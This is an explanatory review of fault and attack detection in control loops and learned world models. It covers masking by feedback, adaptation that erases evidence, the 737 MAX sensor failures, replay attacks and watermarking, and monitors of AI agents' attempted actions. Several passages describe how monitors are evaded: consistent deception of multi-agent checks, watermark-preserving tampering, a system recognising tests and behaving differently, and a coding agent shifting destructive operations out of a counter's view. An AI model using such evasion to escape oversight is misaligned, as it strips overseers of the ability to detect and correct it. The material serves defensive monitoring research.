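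In *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models*, Zhu, Li and Tang (2026) examined what happens when a fault is not on the list. The faults they studied were errors in how software passes commands to a robot, such as swapping two axes or reversing the gripper. They altered the commands in recordings of 432 episodes and kept the recorded outcomes, so no robot carried out a faulty command.

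At a false alarm rate of 2.5 per cent, the residual of a linear model detected 46.1 per cent of the altered transitions. A model that could represent several normal outcomes of the same command detected 65.7 per cent. To identify the fault, the method tried the inverse of each listed fault and chose the one that made the transition look most normal. It was right 94.6 per cent of the time, including transitions that had raised no alarm.

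The method did much worse when the researchers left the reversal of one axis off the list. It recognised only 37.2 per cent of these reversals as unknown and labelled 64.7 per cent as swapped axes. An automatic correction based on this label would have added a second error. The method also performed poorly on other robots, detecting only 10.6 to 12.1 per cent of the faults on three tasks from another collection of recordings.

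### Checks based on conserved quantities

Some residuals need no prediction because they measure violations of a known physical or mathematical relation. For example, the energy of a frictionless pendulum stays constant, and the squares of an angle's sine and cosine always add up to 1. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) uses such relations to find errors in the simulators that train AI agents. Each relation gives one residual, and the pattern of violated relations shows where the error lies.

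They introduced 15 faults into simulations of a double pendulum and a robot arm, including wrong masses and swapped sensor readings. Without measurement noise, the method detected all 15 faults and correctly identified the violated relations. Seven of the faults involved a single wrong physical parameter, and the method identified that parameter each time. With a little noise, it detected 12 of the 15 faults and identified the parameter in only two of the seven cases.

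Directly comparing the faulty and healthy simulators from identical starting points detected all 15 faults, even with noise, but did not identify which relation was violated. A standard statistical test given the same residuals identified the right relation in 14 cases. The benefit therefore comes mainly from having a trusted list of relations, which someone must supply.

The researchers also compared 350 pairs of simulator releases. They found no changes in the dynamics, but in one simulator, part of each observation came from an earlier moment than the rest. The resulting error was about 6 billionths, too small to affect training. In the double pendulum, the standard time step made the simulated energy drift so much that the energy check missed even a 30 per cent error in a mass or length.

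Conserved quantities can distinguish an error in a learned world model from a fault elsewhere. If the model's predictions violate a conservation law that the real system obeys, the model is wrong, whatever the sensors read. If the sensor readings violate the law, the fault is in the sensors or the plant. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) gives an example of a model error. A neural simulator's trajectories approximated the true motion, but their energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true trajectories.

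A conservation law is a useful check only where the law holds. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) tested whether violations of conservation laws reveal errors in a learned model of a bouncing ball. Energy was a fairly good indicator, with an average AUC of 0.80. Momentum was no better than chance, because the ball's momentum changes whenever it hits a wall. Friction and motors similarly change a robot's energy, so an energy check on a working robot has to account for the energy that enters and leaves.

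### When the model keeps learning

Many developers respond to prediction errors by training the model further during use, a practice called test-time adaptation. This can restore performance, but it can also remove the evidence of a fault. Suppose the tank's pump delivers only 80 per cent of the commanded flow. If the model learns this, its predictions become correct and the controller can plan well again, but the residual returns to zero even though the pump is still weak.

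In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed the dynamics of four simulated tasks in eight ways, including how the actuators responded, and let a learned world model learn from each new episode. After 500 episodes, the model's prediction error had fallen by 83 per cent on average. The best planning score averaged 0.678, compared with 0.267 for the frozen model. Updating the model improved planning, but a monitor that used the updated model's residual would indicate that the problem was disappearing, even though the altered dynamics remained throughout.

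Adaptation is more harmful when a sensor is faulty. In the tank example, a lasting sensor bias of 1 leaves a residual of 0.1. An updated model can remove this residual by adding 0.1 to every prediction, but it then predicts the wrong readings perfectly. *Staying Alive* (2025), which proposes a method for updating neural networks during operation, describes this danger and recommends combining updates with fault detection.

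How quickly a model absorbs an error depends on the type of error. In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reset a simulator to the same state to try nine different actions from it. This let them divide the prediction error into an offset shared by all the actions and a part that depended on the action. They examined *AdaJEPA* (2026), which updates the world model after each executed group of actions and restores the original weights for each new episode. On an object with an unfamiliar shape, it reduced the squared size of the shared offset to 46 per cent of its original value, but reduced that of the action-dependent part only to 93 per cent. Adding just the shared correction to the frozen model produced 91 per cent of the improvement in planning.

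The error from a weak actuator depends on the action, as the tank's residuals of 0.4 and −0.4 showed, so a shared correction can't remove it. This may help explain why adaptation did poorly in the ACTUS experiments. Li and colleagues tried five adaptation methods, and four of them made the planner less successful on both PushT and Cube than it was with no correction. The fifth, JEPA-TTT, gained only 2.3 percentage points on PushT and 1.3 on Cube. However, it had much less data than in its own tests, and combining it with ACTUS worked slightly better on PushT than ACTUS alone.

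A correction can also introduce error once conditions change. When Niu and colleagues carried a shared correction from one episode to the next, the squared offset was nearly twice that of the frozen model, and planning success was 26 percentage points lower than with a newly fitted correction.

An operator therefore has to decide when to update. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied this decision for attacks on industrial control systems, using five learned detectors on three datasets. They updated only the description of normal residuals, not the models. They also tested a simple rule, which was to update only if the residuals had been far above their expected size for most of the recording. In the eight cases that didn't meet this condition, updating always made attacks harder to detect. In the seven that did, updating helped in four. The average AUC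 was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with updates in every case, and 0.809 when the researchers followed the rule.

The screen used the whole recording, so these figures do not measure how well it would work live. A long attack can also raise the residuals and trigger an update that makes the attack look normal. On a separate set of short industrial batches, only 5 of the 17 recommended updates helped.

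Another solution is to update one copy of the model for planning and keep a frozen copy for monitoring. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Check-VLA that checks a robot's actions against a separately trained, frozen world model. Adapting the planner cannot change the frozen model, so a fault that disturbs its predictions stays visible. Like a frozen baseline, the frozen model will also keep raising alarms about harmless changes until someone decides they are normal.

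## Why do faults disappear when the controller and the monitor share data?

A frozen copy of a world model keeps a fault visible while the planner's copy adapts to it. But even the frozen copy gets its data from a plant the controller is acting on, usually through the same sensors the controller uses. The controller also reacts to the fault, and its reaction can remove the evidence the monitor needs.

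A fault can disappear in this way when two readings come from one source, when the controller holds the monitored quantity at its normal value, or when the plant moves too little for a change in it to be detected. Each case breaks a different assumption of the theory.

### Two readings from one source

In the tank with two level sensors, the residual r1 = y1 − y2 assumes that each sensor can go wrong separately. Suppose instead that a single transducer, the part that turns water pressure into a voltage, feeds two displays. If the transducer acquires a bias s, both displays show x + s, and

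r1 = (x + s) − (x + s) = 0,

however large the bias is and however it changes over time. The comparison can still detect a broken display, because the displays come after the point where the signal divides. It cannot detect any fault before that point.

Comparing the two sensors assumes that they are independent, and here they are not. Their two equations are now the same equation, so the tank has no more redundancy than it had with one sensor. Adding more displays of the same data would not reveal the bias, because they would all agree. Only the residual that uses the tank model still responds to it.

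By analogy, a world model that predicts an internal code has the same weakness. The same encoder network usually turns camera images into codes for both the prediction and the observation that follows. If the encoder misses a crack in the robot's gripper, the crack is missing from both the predicted and the observed code, so subtracting one from the other does not reveal it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

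Independent sensors do not help unless something compares their readings. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the aircraft's nose down when this angle was high, but it used readings from only one of the sensors.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. According to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, Indonesian investigators found that MCAS had relied on a single sensor that gave wrong readings. They also blamed inadequate training and poor maintenance. According to their final report, which the US aviation regulator quotes in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020), a workshop had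 miscalibrated the sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody noticed the error before or after a mechanic installed it on the aircraft. The sensor was off by 21 degrees, according to FlightGlobal.

The Seattle Times reports that the two sensors recorded very different values while the aircraft was still taxiing, so the fault was present in its data before take-off. In the tank's notation, r1 was large, but the controller used only y1. The 737 MAX was supposed to have a warning for this disagreement, but the FAA found that it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

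MCAS also reset whenever the pilots corrected the trim and released the switch, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the investigation attributed the loss of control to a wrong angle-of-attack reading from a single source.

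Boeing's revised software uses both sensors, and the disagreement warning now works on every aircraft. Comparing two sensors cannot identify which one is wrong, but the computer can still withhold a nose-down command when they disagree.

### A controller that keeps the reading normal

Now let the tank have one sensor and a controller that uses it to bring the level back to the target:

u(k) = −0.9y1(k).

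In a healthy tank, this command cancels the 0.9x(k) that would otherwise remain, so a deviation disappears in one step. Suppose the level is at the target when the sensor develops a bias of 1. The sensor reads 1, the controller commands −0.9, and the true level falls to −0.9. The sensor then reads 0.1, and the controller commands −0.09. The level stays at −0.9 because 0.9 × (−0.9) − 0.09 = −0.9.

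A monitor that checks only the reading finds it 0.1 off target, although the level is off by 0.9. If the pump had stayed at its usual rate, the reading would have been off by 1 and the level would have been on target. The controller's response has hidden most of the fault from the monitor, which is called masking. Many industrial controllers go further by adding integral action, a term that keeps changing the command until the reading is exactly on target. The table shows where each quantity settles after the sensor develops a bias of 1.

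| Quantity | Pump at its usual rate | u = −0.9y1 | Integral action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True level | 0 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Sensor reading | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Command | 0 | −0.09 | −0.1 |
| Two-reading residual | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Residual of the zero-gain observer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The controller changes the level, the reading and the command, but it doesn't change either residual. With integral action, the actual level and the level simulated by the zero-gain observer both fall to −1. The sensor reads 0, so the difference between the reading and the simulated level equals the full bias.

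A limit check relies on a fault being free to move the reading, and masking prevents this. The evidence of the fault is in the command instead, and a residual recovers it by subtracting the command's effect. A monitor can't do this without access to the command. If we leave the command u out of the two-reading residual, the residual settles at zero under integral action.

A masked pump fault is less dangerous than a masked sensor fault. If the pump delivers 0.5 too much, integral action lowers the command by 0.5, and the actual level returns to the target. The fault does no harm until the pump reaches the end of its range. If the sensor is biased, the reading also looks normal, but the tank is at the wrong level.

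### When feedback cancels from the residual

The last two rows of the table follow from the formula for the two-reading residual, d(k) + s(k+1) − 0.9s(k). The formula contains neither the level nor the command, so the residual does not depend on whether a person, a fixed schedule or a feedback controller chose the command.

The same holds for linear plants in general. Classens, Ickenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Fault Detection for Closed-Loop Linear Uncertain Systems*, show that with an exact model the residual depends only on disturbances and faults, and has the same formula with or without feedback. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) derives that the effects of faults separate from the loop's normal response, so the output residual is enough to detect them. Varga uses a definition of detectability that requires the residual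 to respond to a fault for every possible control input, including inputs from feedback. Sharing data with the controller therefore does not in itself make a fault undetectable.

Stoustrup, Grimble and Niemann (1997) prove in *Design of Integrated Systems for the Control and Detection of Actuator/Sensor Faults* that if engineers have a good model, they can design the controller and the fault detector separately, because designing them together improves neither control nor detection. A joint design can still be convenient, since both parts can use the same observer. If the model is uncertain and the detector has to work well despite this, separate designs no longer give the best result.

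Suppose the tank's true coefficient has always been 0.95, but the model uses 0.9. The residual then contains an extra term, 0.05x(k), which depends on the controller because the controller affects the level x. With the pump at its usual rate and the level at the target, the extra term is zero, and a bias of 1 still leaves a residual of 0.1. With u = −0.9y1, the controller lowers the level to −0.947, so the extra term becomes −0.047 and the residual falls to 0.053.

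If the true coefficient were 1, the level would settle at −1 and the residual at exactly zero. If it were 0.85, feedback would raise the residual to 0.143. A model error can therefore make the controller hide a fault or exaggerate it.

The controller also affects how high the alarm threshold must be. *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* derives a threshold for uncertain linear plants that grows with certain measures of the controller's size. Reducing these measures improves detection by lowering the threshold. It also improves control by increasing the stability margin, which is the amount of model error the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

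Faults do not always disappear when the controller and the monitor share data. In *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014), the command appears on both sides of the detection condition for a class of nonlinear plants. A larger command can raise the detection threshold, but it can also change how strongly the fault acts on the plant.

The controller and the monitor are more closely coupled when the controller uses an estimate of the fault to compensate for it. Lan and Patton, in *A new strategy for integration of fault estimation within fault-tolerant control*, describe a two-way interaction in which model errors distort the fault estimate, and errors in the estimate disturb the plant through the controller. They therefore design the estimator and the controller together, and illustrate the method on a model of an electric motor.

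Since a learned world model always has some error, feedback never cancels from its residual completely.

### A plant that hardly moves

Suppose the sensor is healthy, but the tank begins to drain faster, so that its coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while the model keeps 0.9. The residual is

r(k+1) = [0.8x(k) + u(k)] − [0.9x(k) + u(k)] = −0.1x(k).

With u = −0.9y1, a deviation of 10 becomes −1, then 0.1, then −0.01, and the residuals over these three steps have the same values. Once the level is at the target, the changed tank produces the same data as a healthy one.

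This is consistent with the theorems about feedback. The change counts as a pump fault of d(k) = −0.1x(k), and the theorems guarantee a response only while d(k) is not zero. The excitation assumption fails because the plant no longer reaches the levels at which its old and new behaviour differ.

The level in a real tank always fluctuates. Suppose random pushes with a standard deviation of 1 act on the level, and a perfect sensor measures it. The residual still averages zero, but an alarm rule can detect a change in the tank by multiplying each residual by the level, as Li and colleagues' score does with the command. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay law predicts that detection will take about 1,800 steps with the controller running, about 660 if the pump is left at its usual rate and the level wanders more widely, and 18 if the operator holds the level at a deviation of 10. The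 law overstates the delay for faint changes, but a controller that holds the level more tightly clearly leaves less evidence that the tank has changed.

Feedback can hide a change even when the plant moves a lot, because it ties the command to the reading. Suppose the coefficient falls to 0.81 and the pump delivers only 90 per cent of each command. The residual is then

[0.81x(k) + 0.9u(k)] − [0.9x(k) + u(k)] = −0.09x(k) − 0.1u(k).

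Because the controller sets u = −0.9x, the two terms cancel at every tank level. Both parts of the tank have changed, but its movement will not show this unless a command departs from that rule.

*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) gives a simulated example with a feedback controller and several candidate models of the plant. Normal operation did not provide enough information to identify the correct model reliably. When the method added a small input, the probability assigned to the correct model was close to 1 after 400 steps.

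When a learned policy always takes the same action in the same situation, its data have the same limitation. The agent's episodes in *Dual-Frontier* are an example.

### Errors that leave no trace

Some sensor errors are undetectable even with an exact model, a known command and plenty of movement. *Multiple Faults Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2020) defines a plant's healthy behaviour as the set of all trajectories it can produce without a fault. A linear residual generator should give zero for every trajectory in this set. If a sensor error turns one healthy trajectory into another, the residual stays at zero.

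In the tank with a coefficient of 1, for example, a constant bias looks like a higher level after the first step.

*Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) gives a condition that also covers nonlinear plants and every possible detector. The condition compares the probability distribution of the data in normal operation with their distribution under the sensor error. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is zero, no detector can do better than a random guess, so an alarm is no more likely with the error than without it. If the divergence is small but not zero, a detector can do only slightly better than chance.

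The same divergence, measured per step, is the D in the delay law, so when it is zero, the predicted delay is infinite. The condition is a theorem about the data, so it limits every detection method, from a simple threshold to a large neural network. Khazraei and Pajic study deliberate attacks, but the condition applies whatever caused the error.

The condition covers only the data that the detector receives, which here are the sensor readings and the controller's internal state. A separate sensor could still reveal the error. Also recording the commands would not help, because the controller calculates them from the same data.

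Commands can help reveal an error that merely keeps the residual below the alarm threshold. In *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023) calculate a set of commands compatible with the plant staying within safe limits. A command outside this set raises an alarm, even if the ordinary fault detector has not responded. They tested the approach in a simulation of three connected tanks.

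### Looking for drift in the control effort

Commands can also reveal gradual changes in the plant. Suppose an operator uses integral action to hold the tank at a deviation of 10. A healthy tank needs a command of 1, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. If the coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the command has to rise to 2. The reading then returns to 10, so the tracking error, the difference between the target and the reading, returns to zero even though the command has doubled.

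Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues combine the two signals in *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics* (European conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society, 2026). For each time window, they calculate the sum of the squared commands, as a measure of effort, and the total size of the tracking error. In a healthy loop the two rise and fall together. A straight line fitted to 100 seconds of normal data explained 92 per cent of the variation in the tracking error. The residual is the difference between a new window's tracking error and the value the line predicts from its effort. Drift should change this residual permanently, and a disturbance only briefly.

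The method was tested on a simulated linear plant with three states and a controller with integral action. The drift was a growing error in the measured output. In one run the drift reached 10, more than five times the largest target value. The tracking error hardly changed, but the commands grew steadily. For a milder drift, with a maximum average of 1, a CUSUM on the residual raised an alarm after about 40 seconds. The method promptly detected a drift three times as large, and the CUSUM raised no alarm in a normal run.

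Baldo and colleagues interpret the result as a loop that maintains its performance with more control effort. This is right if the drift affects the plant's real output. But if the drift is a sensor error, the tracking error is the difference between the target and a wrong reading, and the real output is off by nearly the full amount of the drift. The tank at −1 with a reading of 0 is an example of this.

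Effort is also ambiguous, because the tank's command has to rise when the neighbours draw more water, even though nothing is broken. Like any other signal, effort is informative only with excitation, since a tank held at its target needs a command of zero whether its coefficient is 0.9 or 0.8. Baldo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the simulated plant a new random target every 0.05 seconds, which few real plants would experience. They report no false alarm rates and don't compare their method with an observer that uses a model of the plant. The method's main attraction is that it works without such a model, using signals that the loop already records.

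### Predictions that change their own test data

A model's prediction can also work like a command when people act on it and change the outcome it predicted. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. Checking such a model against outcomes can fail in the same way as checking the tank by its reading.

Suppose a hospital's model correctly predicts that 40 per cent of a group of patients will deteriorate without treatment. Because of the prediction, doctors give these patients a treatment that halves the risk, so only 20 per cent deteriorate. A monitor that subtracts the prediction from the outcome then calculates an error of −20 percentage points for a correct prediction.

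Later the disease becomes more dangerous, and the risk without treatment rises to 80 per cent, but the model still predicts 40 per cent. Treatment again halves the risk, so 40 per cent of patients deteriorate, which matches the prediction. The monitor therefore passes the outdated model, although it flagged the same model when it was accurate. The numbers are invented and the argument is an analogy with masking, but the arithmetic applies wherever people act on a forecast to prevent what it predicts.

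As in the tank, the solution is to give the monitor the command, which here is the treatment. If the monitor accounts for the fact that the patients received treatment and that treatment halves the risk, it should predict that 20 per cent will deteriorate in both periods. The residual is then zero in the first period and 20 percentage points in the second.

But someone has to find out how well the treatment works. If doctors treat every patient the model flags and nobody else, the records contain no comparable untreated patients. The treatment depends on the prediction, just as the tank's command depended on its reading, so nobody can tell from the records whether the disease is more dangerous or the treatment is less effective.

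Retraining on the recorded outcomes can make matters worse. A model trained on the first period would predict a 20 per cent risk for the same kind of patient. If doctors then decided treatment was unnecessary, the rate would return to 40 per cent.

A planner that relies on a world model also affects which of the model's errors are detected. If the model overestimates how well an action will turn out, the planner is likely to choose that action, and the residual then reveals the error. If the model underestimates it, for example by wrongly predicting that a robot will slip on a certain floor, the planner avoids that floor. The prediction is then never compared with an observation, so the error can last as long as the planner keeps following the model.

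## What makes hidden faults detectable again?

If a planner avoids a floor because it wrongly predicts that the robot will slip, someone has to measure the floor another way or send the robot across it to find the error. Similarly, when a controller masks a fault, control engineers can add a measurement from outside the loop or disturb the loop on purpose and look for the response. They also have methods for detecting altered signals and faulty controllers.

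### A measurement outside the loop

Suppose integral action holds the tank's biased sensor reading at 0 while the true level is −1. A worker who dips a measuring stick into the tank measures −1, so the sensor and the stick differ by the full bias of 1. The controller can't remove this difference, because a change in the level moves both readings equally. This check needs no model of the tank, and one stick reading a day is enough if the drift is slow.

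The controller should not use the stick. If it regulated the average of the two readings, the level would settle at −0.5 and the stick would show only half the error. The stick also does not reveal some faults, such as a changed coefficient when the level is on target.

Outside measurements can be wrong too, so a monitor may need several. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out what a monitor needs in a mobile phone network. In this network, a learned policy shifts load between cells, the areas that base stations cover. The monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the load leaves an agreed range. Many of the monitor's measurements come from phones, and an attacker who owns phones can falsify the measurements they send.

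Let q be the number of measurement channels the attacker controls. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor can guarantee safety exactly when the network is 2q-sparse observable, which means that after any 2q channels are removed, the rest still determine the state. In the tank, one sensor is false, so q is 1. If two level sensors read 0 and 1, either could be the false one. If three sensors read 0, 0 and 1, the one reading 1 must be false. Three sensors meet the condition because removing any two leaves one, which is enough to determine the level.

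The number is 2q because the attacker has to falsify only half of the channels on which a safe and an unsafe state differ. The monitor then can't tell which half is false. The theorem assumes a linear plant, no measurement noise, no reaction delay, a fixed set of corrupted channels, and a policy that can drive the network into the hidden unsafe state. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer makes safety certain.

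Sometimes the remaining channels need to determine only the quantity on which safety depends, not the whole state. Al-Eryani tested this weaker condition on a simulated ring of six cells, with six measurements from phones and two trusted counters inside base stations. The monitor tolerated one corrupted channel if every cell mattered, two if only one cell mattered, and three if only the total load mattered. It still tolerated only one if three alternating cells mattered.

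Adding a third trusted counter had a larger effect. The three counters determined the state by themselves, so the monitor could tolerate false data on all six phone channels. This benefit depended on knowing which channels to trust. If any of the nine channels could have been false, the monitor would have tolerated false data on only two.

Al-Eryani also simulated an attack on two channels of the network that could tolerate an attack on only one. One monitor accepted the explanation of the data that suited the attacker. It never intervened, although the load passed the safe limit of 1 at step 16 and eventually reached 52.9. A more cautious monitor acted on the worst state consistent with the data. It kept the load below 0.6 but had to take control from the policy at step 13. An attacker can force such an interruption at will by pushing the load towards the limit.

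These results also apply to AI agents that check one another's messages. Al-Eryani gave each of five simulated agents a trust score based on how well their reports matched. When one agent's report was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02, but when an attacker deceived all five consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even though the network had left its safe range. If a monitor reads only the agents' messages, the attacker can reach every channel it uses, so under this theorem it can't tolerate even one corrupted channel.

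An engineer who learns the plant model from data can overestimate this protection. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples, and an error of about 0.14 per cent raised the calculated tolerance from one channel to three, although the true tolerance was still one. The fitted model contained tiny differences between states that looked identical in the real plant, so Al-Eryani recommends ignoring differences below a stated minimum size. All of these tests were calculations or simulations, and most used the same six-cell ring.

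A learned system's equivalent of the measuring stick is a held-out measurement, one that nobody uses to train the model, choose its actions or update it. A robot could have a second camera whose images never reach its world model. Comparing the two cameras' images is ordinary fault detection, but the 2q condition applies to the robot only by analogy unless a known linear model describes the robot. The measurement is kept out of training because a policy trained on it would learn to keep it normal, much as a controller keeps its sensor reading normal.

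### A deliberate disturbance

Excitation is easy to restore. Suppose the tank is at its target, the controller uses u = −0.9y1, and the coefficient has fallen unnoticed to 0.8. An operator adds 2 to the command for one step. The level rises to 2, as it would in a healthy tank. At the next step the changed tank drains faster than the model predicts, and the residual is −0.1 × 2 = −0.2.

The same pulse can show which fault is present. The table gives the residuals over three steps, without noise.

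| What has changed | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficient 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| Pump delivers 90% of each command | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Coefficient 0.81 and pump delivers 90% | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor bias of 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fourth row shows the pair of changes that cancelled each other at every level under feedback. The pulse reveals them because it makes the command depart from the controller's rule.

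Choosing inputs in this way is called active fault diagnosis. The engineer lists the possible faults, calculates the residual sequence each would produce for a given input, and looks for the smallest input that makes these sequences distinguishable. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* added its small input for this purpose.

The drawback is that the pulses have to move the plant out of its normal state. The evidence from each pulse grows with the square of its size, so small pulses reveal little. If random disturbances to the level have a standard deviation of 1, a pulse of 2 gives only about 0.02 nats of evidence that the coefficient has changed. At one false alarm per 10,000 pulses, the delay law predicts detection after about 460 pulses. Pulses of 20 would reduce this to about five, but few operators would accept such swings in the level.

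Test signals don't help with every fault either. The sensor bias leaves the same residual of 0.1 whatever the operator does, and in a tank with a coefficient of 1, the bias still leaves no lasting residual.

A robot with a learned world model could apply the method directly by making occasional test movements, since a weak motor causes a larger error when the command is larger. Li and colleagues' detection law suggests that such movements would help their ACTUS monitor, but this is an inference, not an experimental result. The movements would also have to stay within the range where the world model is accurate, or the model's errors would look like faults.

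### A secret signal in the command

An attacker could record the tank's readings during normal operation and later play them back to the controller while tampering with the pump. If the tank has a perfect sensor and random disturbances change its level, the controller u = −0.9y1 makes healthy readings vary randomly around zero, with no pattern over time. The recording has exactly the same statistics, so no test on the readings and commands can detect the replay.

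The controller can prevent this by adding a small random number to each command and sharing the number only with the monitor, a method called watermarking. The next reading from a healthy tank contains that number, so the monitor can recognize a replayed reading by the old number in it. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015), which designs such inputs to detect counterfeit sensor readings.

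If the random pushes have a standard deviation of 1 and the watermark has one of 0.5, the delay law predicts that the monitor will detect a replay after about 67 steps, at one false alarm per 10,000. This watermark raises the variance of the level by a quarter. Doubling its size reduces the delay to about 14 steps, but makes the variance twice what it would be without a watermark.

Watermarking requires control over an actuator, as Al-Eryani points out, so a monitor that can only read data can't use it. A well-informed attacker can also leave the watermark intact. For example, if the attacker adds 1 to every pump command and subtracts exactly the resulting rise in level from the readings, the secret numbers still appear in the readings where the monitor expects them.

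Developers of learned monitors can do something similar by inserting cases with known answers at random times. If a filter for harmful requests lets through a harmful request that the developers inserted, either the filter has failed or the request never reached it. This is only an analogy, because no plant model predicts how the filter should respond to other inputs. The filter could handle every test case correctly and still fail on a kind of request that the developers didn't test.

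*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* comes closer to a real application because it used prompts as test signals on working services. Such prompts don't need to be secret if the aim is to find accidental changes, but secrecy matters if the system could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### Protecting the residual

The attacker who corrects the readings goes undetected because the ordinary residual compares only the command the controller sent with the reading it received. In the tank, the extra flow of 1 per step puts the level 1 above normal, then 1.9, then 2.71, and eventually 10. The attacker subtracts these amounts from the readings, so the residual stays at zero. Ding and colleagues prove that, for noise-free linear plants, an attack is invisible to every linear observer-based detector exactly when the sent command and received reading fit the healthy plant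 model.

Their solution is a second residual, which checks the controller's rule instead of the tank's physics. In a simple version, a small computer beside the tank adds 0.9 times the local sensor reading to the command that reached the pump. The rule is u = −0.9y1, so the sum should be zero. During the attack, the sum is 1 plus 0.9 times the hidden rise in level, so it starts at 1 and climbs towards 10.

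The computer has to send this sum to the monitor, and an attacker who knows the formula could falsify the sum as well, so the formula needs to be secret. In the tank example, the computer can replace 0.9 with a factor f that keeps changing in an order known only to the computer and the monitor. The monitor calculates what the sum should be from f and the reading it received. The attack leaves a mismatch of 1 plus f times the hidden rise, which the attacker can't remove without knowing f. Replaying old sums doesn't work well because they contain old values of f.

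Ding and colleagues' general method switches between several sets of filter gains in the same way. Unlike a watermark, the switching affects only the monitoring signal, so it detects replayed readings without disturbing the plant. *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) adds two more forms of residual for attacks designed to escape detection. It suggests switching to them for short periods, which also makes the system harder for an eavesdropper to learn. Without an attack, the control loop behaves the same whichever form is used.

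Another design by Ding and colleagues places part of the controller beside the plant and sends residuals over the network instead of sensor readings. When there is no attack, these residuals are just noise, so an eavesdropper can't use them to work out the plant model. The local part of the controller also keeps the plant stable if the connection fails.

The proofs assume an exact linear model and attacks that add a signal to the data. Ding and colleagues write that the methods would work in the laboratory but need changes before industry can use them. They had begun an experiment with three connected tanks but had no results to report.

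Encoding protects only the route between the plant and the monitor. If the physical sensor is biased, the computer beside the tank and the controller use the same wrong reading, so the second residual stays at zero. Only the ordinary residual can respond to the bias. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* uses both residuals to detect faults and attacks at the same time.

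For a learned policy, the second residual would require a copy of the policy. The monitor would run the copy on observations recorded beside the robot and compare its output with the command that reached the motors. A difference would show that something had altered the observations or the command in transit. If the policy chooses actions at random, the copy would need the same random numbers. This method is only analogous to Ding and colleagues' method, and their proofs don't cover neural networks.

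### Recording what the controller tried to do

A controller can be faulty even when the rest of the system works. Suppose a learned policy starts requesting a pump command of 3 when the tank is already at its target. A safety gate blocks the request and sends 0 instead. The level stays on target, and the residual is zero because the tank responds correctly to the command it received. The fault appears only in a log of the policy's original requests.

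*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses such logs in a mathematical model of an AI agent, such as one that trades shares. The agent has a few risk levels, such as exposure and borrowing, which return to normal after small disturbances. When the agent misbehaves, its actions push these levels in some direction, but a controller can cancel the push. Monitors record the attempted actions, such as drafted orders, and the resulting risk levels, but each monitor may cover only part of them.

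If no controller intervenes, the average change in the measured risk levels after time t is

H A⁻¹(I − e^(−At))μ = Hμt − HAμt²/2 + …

Here μ is the push, A describes how the levels return to normal and affect one another, and H selects the levels that the monitors measure. At first, the measured change grows in proportion to t if the monitors measure the level that the agent pushes, and with t² or more slowly if they measure only another level that the pushed one influences.

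The theorem divides violations into three classes:

- Some are visible in the attempted actions. They appear there immediately, whether or not a controller cancels their effect.
- Some are visible only in the risk levels. They take time to appear, and a controller that keeps the levels normal can hide them.
- Some are visible in neither. More frequent or more accurate measurements of the same kind don't help.

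Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the last class with a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations but don't record what the operations affect. If the agent moves from a scratch copy to the main code and performs the same number of operations, the count doesn't change. Adding more counters wouldn't reveal the violation, but one monitor that recorded the target of each operation would.

In the simulations, monitors of attempted actions detected a violation after about 1.3 sampling intervals, however slowly the risk levels responded. Monitors of the risk levels took longer when those levels responded more slowly. When a violation was invisible, the monitor's estimated probability of a violation stayed at its starting value of 0.5. The simulations use illustrative parameters and no data from deployed agents, so they check only the formulas, and the case for recording attempts is a structural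 argument.

Recording attempts is useful only if someone can act on them in time. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. The calculated detection time is about 3.5 seconds for monitors that sample every 0.1 seconds, but more than 1,000 seconds for monitors that sample every 30 seconds, long after the agent has passed the limit.

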